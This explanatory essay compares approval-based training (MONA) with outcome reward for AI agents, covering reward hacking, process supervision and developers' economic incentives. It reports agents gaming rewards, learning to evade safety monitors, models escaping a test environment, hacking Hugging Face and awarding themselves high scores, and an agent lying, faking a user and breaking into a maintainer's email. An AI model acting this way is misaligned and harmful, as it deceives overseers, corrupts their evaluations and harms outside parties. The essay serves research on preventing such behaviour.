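These results show that a short-sighted agent can learn a long task from good forecasts. But the researchers got their forecasts from an agent that could already play perfectly, and a developer who had such an agent would not need to train another. The results therefore don't show how hard it is to get good forecasts without one.

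### From forecasts to outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues divide their range of approval designs into six kinds, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies each one to the booking agent.

| Basis of the rating | Rating a choice of flight |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | She approves only of flights that fit a trip she could arrange |
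| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | She can approve of a route she would never have thought of, if she sees why it helps |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders may expect a high score without telling her that it depends on a false student declaration |
| The overseer finishes the task and sees the result | The agent may nudge her into a mistake that raises the score |
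| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The real trip takes place and supplies the rating | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The coding and loan experiments used the second design, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer benefits from this design because judging a plan can be easier than devising one. They left others to measure how reward and safety differ across the designs in a realistic task.

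MONA earns less measured reward almost by definition, so a developer who watches only the training score will often see what Farquhar and colleagues, in a post about the study, call a "worse-looking agent", even if the agent has become more useful. To tell whether it has, the developer needs a separate evaluation that is never used in training.

They do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it does catastrophic harm, so better monitoring should come first. They make an exception where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

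In the comments on the post, Shah considered how an agent trained this way would book a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu" instead of "Book". She would then see the menu and approve of going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but not to be useless. He did not say how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly mistakes.

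Nobody has measured the total resources that training with approval needs in a realistic task. Lindner told Filan that training one step at a time saves some computation, but he agreed that producing the approval probably takes more resources than this saves. In some experiments, though, MONA needed less data because it found good first steps more easily and then explored from there. The team had tried more realistic tasks, but the language models of the time were too weak for any kind of multi-step reinforcement learning to work well on them. Lindner expected such tests to be much easier by the time of the interview.

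### When the overseer has to learn

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. He trained one simple model to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. He used the difference between the two predictions as the approval for the move.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
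|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The gap of 88 percentage points between the perfect overseer and the learned one can't safely be attributed to the change of overseer, because the runs also differed in length, as the last column shows. The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and those runs were about 650 times longer than Heath's best one. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. A game can last 50 moves, so 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length games, compared with about 20,000 in a run of a million steps.

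After so little practice, the agent would probably have played badly with exact approval too. Its average true score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until time runs out. To measure how much learned approval lowers the score, one would have to train agents with exact and learned approval for the same number of steps, and long enough for the agent with exact approval to succeed.

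The absence of cheating is equally hard to interpret. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that rarely manages one box has little opportunity to cheat. Heath points out that with longer training it might learn the task or learn to exploit the learned overseer's mistakes. He attributes the low score to too little training, notes that most of his results come from single runs, and treats the study as a pilot.

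### Marking the steps of a calculation

School mathematics provides more data, because researchers can mark each line of a solution (usually called process supervision) as well as the final answer. According to Lindner, some people once used this term for exactly what MONA does, but it now usually means rewarding each step and training on the sum of the rewards. Most process supervision is therefore only a partial test of approval, and in the MONA experiments, models given ordinary training with step rewards did learn to cheat.

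An early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), came closer to a full test. It trained a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. One version was trained to copy complete solutions written by people. Another was given five worked examples and then trained only on whether its final answers were right. When each version generated 96 solutions per problem and the final answer was chosen by vote, the imitation-trained model got 22.3 per cent of the problems wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5 per cent. Imitation required hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, compared with one to four for outcome training.

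The bigger difference was in the reasoning. When the final answer was right, the imitation-trained model's solution contained a faulty step 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the outcome-trained model. People disagreed about many of these faults, so the figures are rough.

The most relevant part of the study treated every step as a separate task. The model proposed 96 possible next lines, a reward model trained on human marks selected the best, and the process continued from there. The model then learned to copy the resulting solutions. This is approval-based training in the strict sense, because each choice depended only on a rating of that line. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues used a reward model trained on final answers to choose among complete solutions. Both versions started from the same model, which had been trained by imitation.

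| Training after copying human solutions | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| On right or wrong final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| On a learned score for whole solutions | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| On a learned rating of each line | 34.4% | 12.9% |

The line-by-line method did about as well as training on final answers when the model made one attempt, and slightly better when it could choose among 96 attempts. The learned score for whole solutions did about 3 points better than the line-by-line method on one attempt, but practically the same on the best of 96. In this experiment, rating single steps reduced the model's ability little or not at all, but it required people to mark 9,856 lines.

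The overseers also had unusual help, since the people who marked the lines could see a correct solution and the reward model trained on their marks had first been trained on final answers. Someone overseeing a new chip design would have no correct solution to consult. Uesato and colleagues give chip layout as an example of a task where a program can measure the outcome, in power consumption and area, but rating the steps takes detailed expertise. They recommend outcome feedback where a complete and reliable measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

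In mathematics the two kinds of feedback may also be unusually similar, because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, whereas in a booking task a false declaration can lead straight to the right price. The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human marks on individual steps 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent. This is apparently because checking the reasoning was easier to learn than working out the answer.

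*Let's Verify Step by Step*, from OpenAI, used harder problems and 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a simple vote. The researchers did not train the problem-solving model on these judgements, so they measured only which feedback makes a better judge of solutions.

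The study also explains why marking steps may take less extra labour than the number of labels suggests. The markers stopped at the first mistake. Without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution must also find a mistake to establish that it is wrong, and so has already done most of the work of marking its steps.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the project that produced R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned model that scores the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers then have to keep retraining it.

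Steps are hard to define, which is a problem for approval in particular, although less so for an agent that clicks and sends messages than for one that thinks in paragraphs. Reward hacking is a problem for any learned judge, and the training described in *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned rewards for final answers in mathematics too. So DeepSeek was choosing between a fixed rule that checked answers and a learned model that scored steps, and the rule's advantage might have come from being fixed rather than from checking answers.

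Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, removed that difference by using a program to check both final answers and steps. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. One version received a reward for a correct final answer, and another received a reward equal to the proportion of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. The model rewarded for steps got 63.7 per cent of the test problems right, and the model rewarded for answers got 53.8 per cent.

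The 10-point gap is large, but the step reward contained much more information because it drew on a complete worked solution to every problem. It also gave a single score for the whole solution rather than rating each step. When the two rewards were combined, with 90 per cent of the weight on the answer and 10 per cent on the steps, the model scored 49.3 per cent, lower than with either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the result.

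The model rewarded for steps did not reason more soundly, either. On a sample of 45 problems, 22 per cent of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent for the model rewarded for answers and 56 per cent for the original model. It wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The program checked whether the numbers in each step matched, and the model learned to produce matching numbers. The people who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues could also judge whether a step made sense.

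How the researchers obtained the step rewards affects the results of these studies at least as much as the choice to reward steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main ways of obtaining them. Experts can mark the steps by hand, which is slow and expensive, or a program can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and use the share of successes as that step's label. If 12 of 16 attempts from step six succeed, step six gets 0.75. This second method needs no human marks and has made step labels plentiful. But Farquhar and colleagues rule out these labels, the cheapest available, for MONA because they come from the outcome, so a step that sets up a successful trick would earn a high score.

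Training on outcomes may also teach models to judge individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work, yet they became better at finding the first wrong step. On tasks for agents, three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail by leaving something out. If the booking agent never asks about baggage, none of its twenty actions is clearly the mistake. Such omissions make it harder to learn about steps from outcomes, but they are also a problem for an overseer who rates one action at a time.

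### What the alignment tax measures

Researchers have published many more measurements of the "alignment tax" than direct tests of approval. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human preferences, is the best-known early case. It can seem natural to read these figures as the price of training by approval, but they answer a different question. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

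$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on tests of general ability, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares a model with its own earlier version. To find the extra cost of approval, one would have to compare two trained models that started from the same point, one trained by approval and the other on outcomes.

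Some invented scores show how far apart the answers can be.

| Test | Before training | After approval | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking trips | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Unrelated mathematics | 70 | 66 | 64 |

On booking, approval has an alignment tax of −20 points, which is a large gain, but it scores 5 points lower than outcome reward. On mathematics, approval has a tax of 4 points and scores 2 points higher than outcome reward. A developer who knew only the tax would be wrong on both tests about which method scores higher.

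The tax also provides little evidence about approval in long tasks because most chatbot training rates one answer at a time. Lindner remarked to Filan that this is already "kind of MONA". When the whole answer is a single action, there are no later rewards to leave out, so shortening the horizon changes nothing. The measured losses must have another cause, such as the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues studied or a poor choice of training examples.

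The measurements also vary widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two models at alignment strengths of 0 and 2. On GSM8K, the stronger setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.2 to 65.5, but Llama 3.1-8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed what models read about AI early in training, rather than using preferences, and found average losses of 2 to 4 percentage points.

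*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes some loss of ability as inevitable. It cites one study in which training on human preferences weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and another in which a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. But *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax so that it can be zero, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

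DeepSeek's figures support the more open view. The last round of R1's training mixed reasoning problems with general requests. It raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well answers suit users, from 75.6 to 92.3. The model's score on the AIME mathematics test also rose, from 78.1 to 79.8. But that round still rewarded correct reasoning, which may have kept the mathematics score from falling.

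## Would developers pay the extra cost?

Even a modest extra cost can keep a developer from using a safer training method if its rivals don't use it. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argued that a superintelligent system doesn't have to pursue goals, since programs can choose actions in other ways. But he thought superintelligent systems would probably pursue goals anyway because doing so is economically efficient, and he called for a search for alternatives that are also efficient.

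Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who writes about AI safety, replied in the comments that goal-directed agents give economic efficiency "for free". Anyone who builds something else has to achieve efficiency and safety at the same time, he argued, and competitive pressure may push them back towards a goal-directed agent.

### Efficiency for free

Dai and Shah's argument is about what a finished agent does, but it also applies to training. An agent rewarded for cheap trips can learn to buy two single tickets instead of a return before anyone at the company has noticed the saving. Approval would teach it this only if the overseer recognised the saving, and imitation only if the demonstrator already knew about it.

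The drift that Dai feared could happen through a series of sensible decisions. A developer that trains by approval might send its overseers a monthly report on which trips worked out, so that they rate better. Later it might show them how each trip ended before they rate the steps. The ratings would then depend on results, and the method would be much closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Imitation can drift too, because a developer that deletes the records of failed trips and copies only the successful ones is selecting behaviour by its outcome. Each change would probably improve the agent, and none would feel to the developer like abandoning the method.

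Shah mostly agreed with Dai and said the point changed his view significantly. He answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so the alternatives don't have to be as efficient to compete with it. He accepted that people might build the dangerous system anyway, because they underestimate the risk or are in a race, but he hoped to convince them.

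Developers may need convincing of the risk before they choose a safer agent. In an invented example, a goal-directed agent would earn its developer 100 million euros and a safer alternative would earn 80 million. If the goal-directed agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the developer 5 billion, its expected profit falls to 50 million and the alternative is more profitable. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects a profit of 95 million and builds the goal-directed agent.

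Dai did not conclude that goal-directed agents were the better bet. He thought the two approaches about equally unpromising.

### How much is too much?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, written mostly at DeepMind, sets the strictest standard. It says alignment should be "economical", meaning that training an aligned agent should have no drawback in cost or performance compared with other ways of training. Otherwise, somebody has an incentive to build an unaligned one. Its standard for safety is looser, and requires only enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

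Because of this standard, they chose neither imitation nor approval. In their proposal, a user judges what the agent has achieved, and reinforcement learning optimises a reward model trained on her judgements. This still optimises a goal directly, but people provide the measure of the outcome. The user doesn't have to rate every action, which Leike and colleagues consider impractical when an agent can take weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game. She also doesn't have to work out which action deserves the credit. The developer can also adopt a better learning algorithm later and keep the same reward model.

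Demonstrations and ratings of each action's value require a user who already knows roughly how to do the task well. Leike and colleagues say that agents trained this way typically don't become strongly superhuman. Their own proposal assumes that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing good behaviour, which they say isn't true for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Their objection to rating every action is also much weaker if the overseer can rate a small sample.

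Christiano sets a more lenient limit of 10 per cent extra, or perhaps even double the price. He justifies this in his essay on Arbital by arguing that society can coordinate to some extent and has other safeguards. He still prefers to aim for zero extra cost, because an ambitious target exposes flaws, including "minor" inefficiencies, that people might otherwise dismiss. He compares this with Yudkowsky's view that researchers should think about the hardest version of the alignment problem whether or not anyone ought to build such a system.

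A method can exceed these limits now and meet them later, or the reverse, depending on how its cost grows. Suppose a developer spends 10 million euros on training, and using approval adds 2 million. The table shows three ways this extra cost could change as the training budget grows in tenfold steps from 10 million to 10 billion euros.

| Training budget | Extra cost fixed at 2 million | Extra cost fixed at 20% | Extra cost grows twentyfold at each step |
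|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 2 million | 20% |
| 100 million | 2% | 20 million | 40% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 200 million | 80% |
| 10 billion | 0.02% | 2 billion | 160% |

The fixed cost starts above Christiano's 10 per cent and is negligible two steps later. The proportional cost stays above 10 per cent throughout and reaches 2 billion euros by the last row. In the right-hand column, the developer eventually pays more than double. This could happen if stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to catch, so that each new model needs more ratings, and more careful ones.

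In a race, the delay may matter more than the money. If the resources developers can put into training double every $T$ months, a method that costs a fraction $x$ more reaches any given scale later by

$$T\log_2(1+x)$$

months. With a doubling every year, an overhead of 10 per cent costs about seven weeks, and a doubled price costs a full year. A developer three months ahead of its rivals could afford about 19 per cent before losing its lead. Christiano's two figures are therefore further apart than they look. One company might accept seven weeks by itself, but it would probably accept a year only if its rivals did too.

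The formula assumes that developers can buy the extra ratings immediately. If a careful overseer needs six months to judge a new kind of work, a larger budget may not make her faster.

Christiano's two figures don't cover a loss of ability, which developers could find harder to accept than a higher price. Farquhar and colleagues openly accept such a loss. Their method, MONA, gives up very good plans that no human can follow, and they think this is probably worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems. They also want to limit the loss. When a commenter proposed letting a trusted, weaker model make the decisions on a stronger model's advice, Shah objected that this would sacrifice more ability than MONA does, because only the weaker model could serve as the agent. Developers can apply MONA to their best model.

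### Why haven't companies done it already?

If approval could train capable agents at little extra cost, companies would presumably be using it. A commenter called Daniel asked the MONA team about this for agents that operate a computer. If the method works, he wrote, "why haven't the corporations done it already?"

Shah, who worked for one of those corporations, declined to speculate about their reasons. But he said that the leading AI laboratories were all far from fully competent, and that he could suggest improvements to any of them even if its only aim was more capable models. He added that developers probably didn't want MONA yet, because it often lowers the measured reward and there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time.

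If laboratories overlook good ideas, we can infer little about approval's cost from their not using it on long tasks. If they were right not to want it, approval probably cost more than it was worth to them at the time, and the case for it depends on reward hacking becoming more serious.

Shah used the same argument himself. When another commenter suggested that for a simple job such as booking a restaurant, a developer could just ask the overseer model to choose the clicks, Shah replied that if it were that simple, someone would have released such a product a while ago. The argument is stronger for restaurant booking, because the idea is obvious and easy to try, and would make money at once. Approval on long tasks is harder to try, because the developer first has to learn how to produce good ratings, and then the training score may go down even if the agent gets better. Even the MONA team's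 core members moved on to other work after the study.

A developer that waits until reward hacking becomes expensive may also judge approval training unfairly. It will have years of practice at designing outcome rewards and none at producing forecasts for an overseer, so its first approval-trained agent will probably perform poorly.

Companies have adopted approval where it gave them a better product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, as used for chatbots that give a single answer. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* (2026), neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said this technique made today's public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. On-policy distillation spread because a teacher model's feedback on every word makes learning faster. In both cases, safety was at most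 part of the reason developers paid for the feedback.

So the record shows that companies don't avoid approval on principle. But they have not visibly adopted approval of single steps in long tasks, where it would prevent the most reward hacking and the overseer would have the most to foresee.

### What developers use instead

Current training mixes all three methods. In its 2025 account of R1, for example, DeepSeek reports that it alternated copying with outcome reward, and used a learned model of people's preferences only briefly, for answers that no program could check.

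A developer could train the booking agent in much the same way. The agent would learn to use the booking system and write politely from records of experienced travel agents' work. A program would then compare the final booking with the correct one. A program can't easily check whether the message to the traveller is clear, so an AI judge could score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One criterion might be that the message gives the baggage allowance, and another that the check-in time appears near the beginning.

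If the developer adds the judge's score to the final reward and reinforces all twenty of the agent's actions, this is still training on outcomes. The same judge would be giving approval if it scored a chatbot's only answer. So as developers moved from chatbots to agents that take many actions, they could keep their judges and rubrics and still end up much closer to optimising a goal directly.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a simplified version of modern training for agents. The agent gains reward for accomplishing its mission and loses reward when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor misses some violations.

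Outsiders can't easily tell how the leading companies divide their effort among these methods. Christiano complained in November 2026 that the companies hold the key information about AI progress. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data but couldn't publish the results (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). DeepSeek's account is unusually detailed, but other companies may divide their effort differently.

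### The cost of policing a reward

A fair comparison has to include what developers spend to keep outcome reward from teaching the wrong thing. Baum's analysis helps explain why a penalty may not be enough. Suppose the booking agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it follows the rules and 90 per cent of the time when it falsely declares the traveller a student. Success earns 1. The monitor catches a false declaration with probability $q$, and the agent then loses $P$. Cheating pays when

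$$0.9 - qP > 0.6,$$

or when $qP$ is less than 0.3. With a penalty of 1, the monitor has to catch at least 30 per cent of false declarations. With a penalty of 3, it has to catch only 10 per cent.

Raising the penalty can also discourage honest bookings, because monitors sometimes flag them by mistake. If this monitor wrongly flags 7 per cent of honest bookings and the penalty is 10, an honest booking earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, so the agent would do better by refusing to book anything.

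The catch rate can also fall during training, because an agent that gets past the monitor earns more reward. If the monitor starts by catching 40 per cent of false declarations, a penalty of 1 is enough to make honesty more rewarding than cheating. If the agent learns to phrase them so that the monitor catches only 20 per cent, cheating becomes more rewarding again, although nobody has changed the reward. Baum concludes that better monitors help but agents keep learning to evade them, and that more training can make an agent less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve this, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

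An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 followed this pattern on a larger scale. According to Christiano's account in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), OpenAI was testing new models in an isolated environment, and the models found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks. They then inferred that they would be penalised if the evaluators found out. They got onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to get more information about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week, they had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and begun giving themselves high scores.

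The cheating took many steps, most of them useful only because of what came later. In principle, MONA should discourage this kind of cheating, because the final score would not reinforce the earlier steps. But nobody has trained a comparable agent by approval to see whether it would behave differently. An agent in such a test could also carry over habits from other parts of its training.

Christiano used the incident in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He argued that training rewards models highly for good results, and that this encourages them to cheat and work hard to hide it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures with an introduction by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and no available remedy is reliable yet.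 Christiano calls the remedies "promising but partial".

His forecast also depends on how much extra cost developers will accept. If they built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at about 50 per cent. He hopes the real figure is much lower because developers won't do that, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high. He stresses that any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. In a mid-November interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the one-year risk of a takeover was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

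Even so, approval is not an obvious remedy. Hinton said at the lectures that producing answers humans like isn't the same as pursuing the goals they intended (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). That applies to an overseer's approval as much as to a final score. According to BetaKit, Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, told reporters in October that the method is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break down at some point.

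Patel summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Fixing each hack takes people to read through the agent's attempts, work out how it cheated, write a new test and train again. This labour is part of the cost of outcome reward, just as an overseer's hours are part of the cost of approval. The cost doesn't look fixed, because a more capable agent can find loopholes that its predecessor missed.

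### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Much of the apparent saving from outcome reward comes from tasks that a program can mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that progress on those has been rapid. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

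Kapoor and colleagues measured abilities and did not compare training methods, so their result doesn't show that outcome reward caused the gap. Long, open-ended tasks may simply be harder. But one would expect such a gap if developers train most heavily on tasks they can check.

When an AI is trained to write research papers, somebody has to judge the work whether the developer uses approval or optimises the goal directly. The extra cost of approval is therefore only the difference between judging the steps and judging the finished paper. That difference could still be large, because a reviewer might need a day to read a paper but weeks to follow every decision that led to it. But a reviewer who sees a fatal mistake in the design of an experiment can save the cost of running it.

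The gap may also be closing. Infobae reports that Christiano, in his second lecture, cited a Center for AI Safety test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had completed fewer than 2 per cent acceptably, and the figure is now around 40 per cent. Whether a freelancer's work is acceptable is often a matter of judgement, so AI has improved at some tasks that are hard to assess with a simple check. Developers may therefore get further with their present mix of methods than the rejected papers suggest, and have less reason to use step-by-step approval.

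### Who gets the bill?

Some of the harm from reward hacking falls on the developer. If a coding agent learns to pass tests with programs that don't work, customers notice and may go elsewhere. When models alter their own test scores, the developer no longer knows how good they are. Even a developer with no concern for the public therefore has a reason to fix the reward, or to try training by approval if fixes become too expensive.

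The choice also harms people who had no say in it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a separate company. Field describes another case, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent lied to him, invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into his email. The maintainer worked for neither the institute nor Anthropic.

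The harms so far seem small. Christiano told reporters that the OpenAI incident and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", though he warned that more powerful systems could do irreversible harm. Based on present harms alone, a company could reasonably decide that outcome reward is still the better choice, even if it had to compensate every victim in full.

The large, unlikely accident is different. Convincing developers that the danger is real, as Shah hoped to do in replying to Dai, is not enough by itself if they don't expect to pay for all the damage. In the example with the 5-billion-euro accident, a developer who believed in the 1 per cent risk chose the safer agent because it counted the whole loss as its own. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost falls from 50 million euros to 5 million, and the goal-directed agent is more profitable again.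 Ignoring nine-tenths of the harm has the same effect as underestimating the risk tenfold. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so others must bear some of the loss from a big enough disaster, whatever the law requires.

Even a developer that cares about the harm to others may doubt that paying more will prevent it. If a rival trains a similar agent on outcomes a few weeks later, the public faces the same risk and the careful company has lost its lead. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano indicated in his second lecture that there are also risks in not using powerful AI while other companies and countries do.

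Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to think the pressure is weaker than it feels inside the industry. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how capable the models are. A hospital that takes two years to introduce a new system may not care whether its supplier's model arrived seven weeks late. A delay would matter more in a race to automate AI research, because a small lead could help the leader build its next model sooner.

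Farquhar, writing about MONA's larger purpose, hopes a coalition could form around AI that is good enough instead of AI that pursues its goals as hard as possible. He thinks people might support this if they were confident they would still get the benefits they want, but he calls it a hope and a gamble. In his third lecture, Christiano likewise called for shared safety standards and international coordination. If every leading developer accepted the same 10 per cent overhead, their models would all arrive about seven weeks later and no developer would lose its place. Such an agreement would have to cover how developers train their models as well as how the finished models behave, and outsiders can rarely check the training now.
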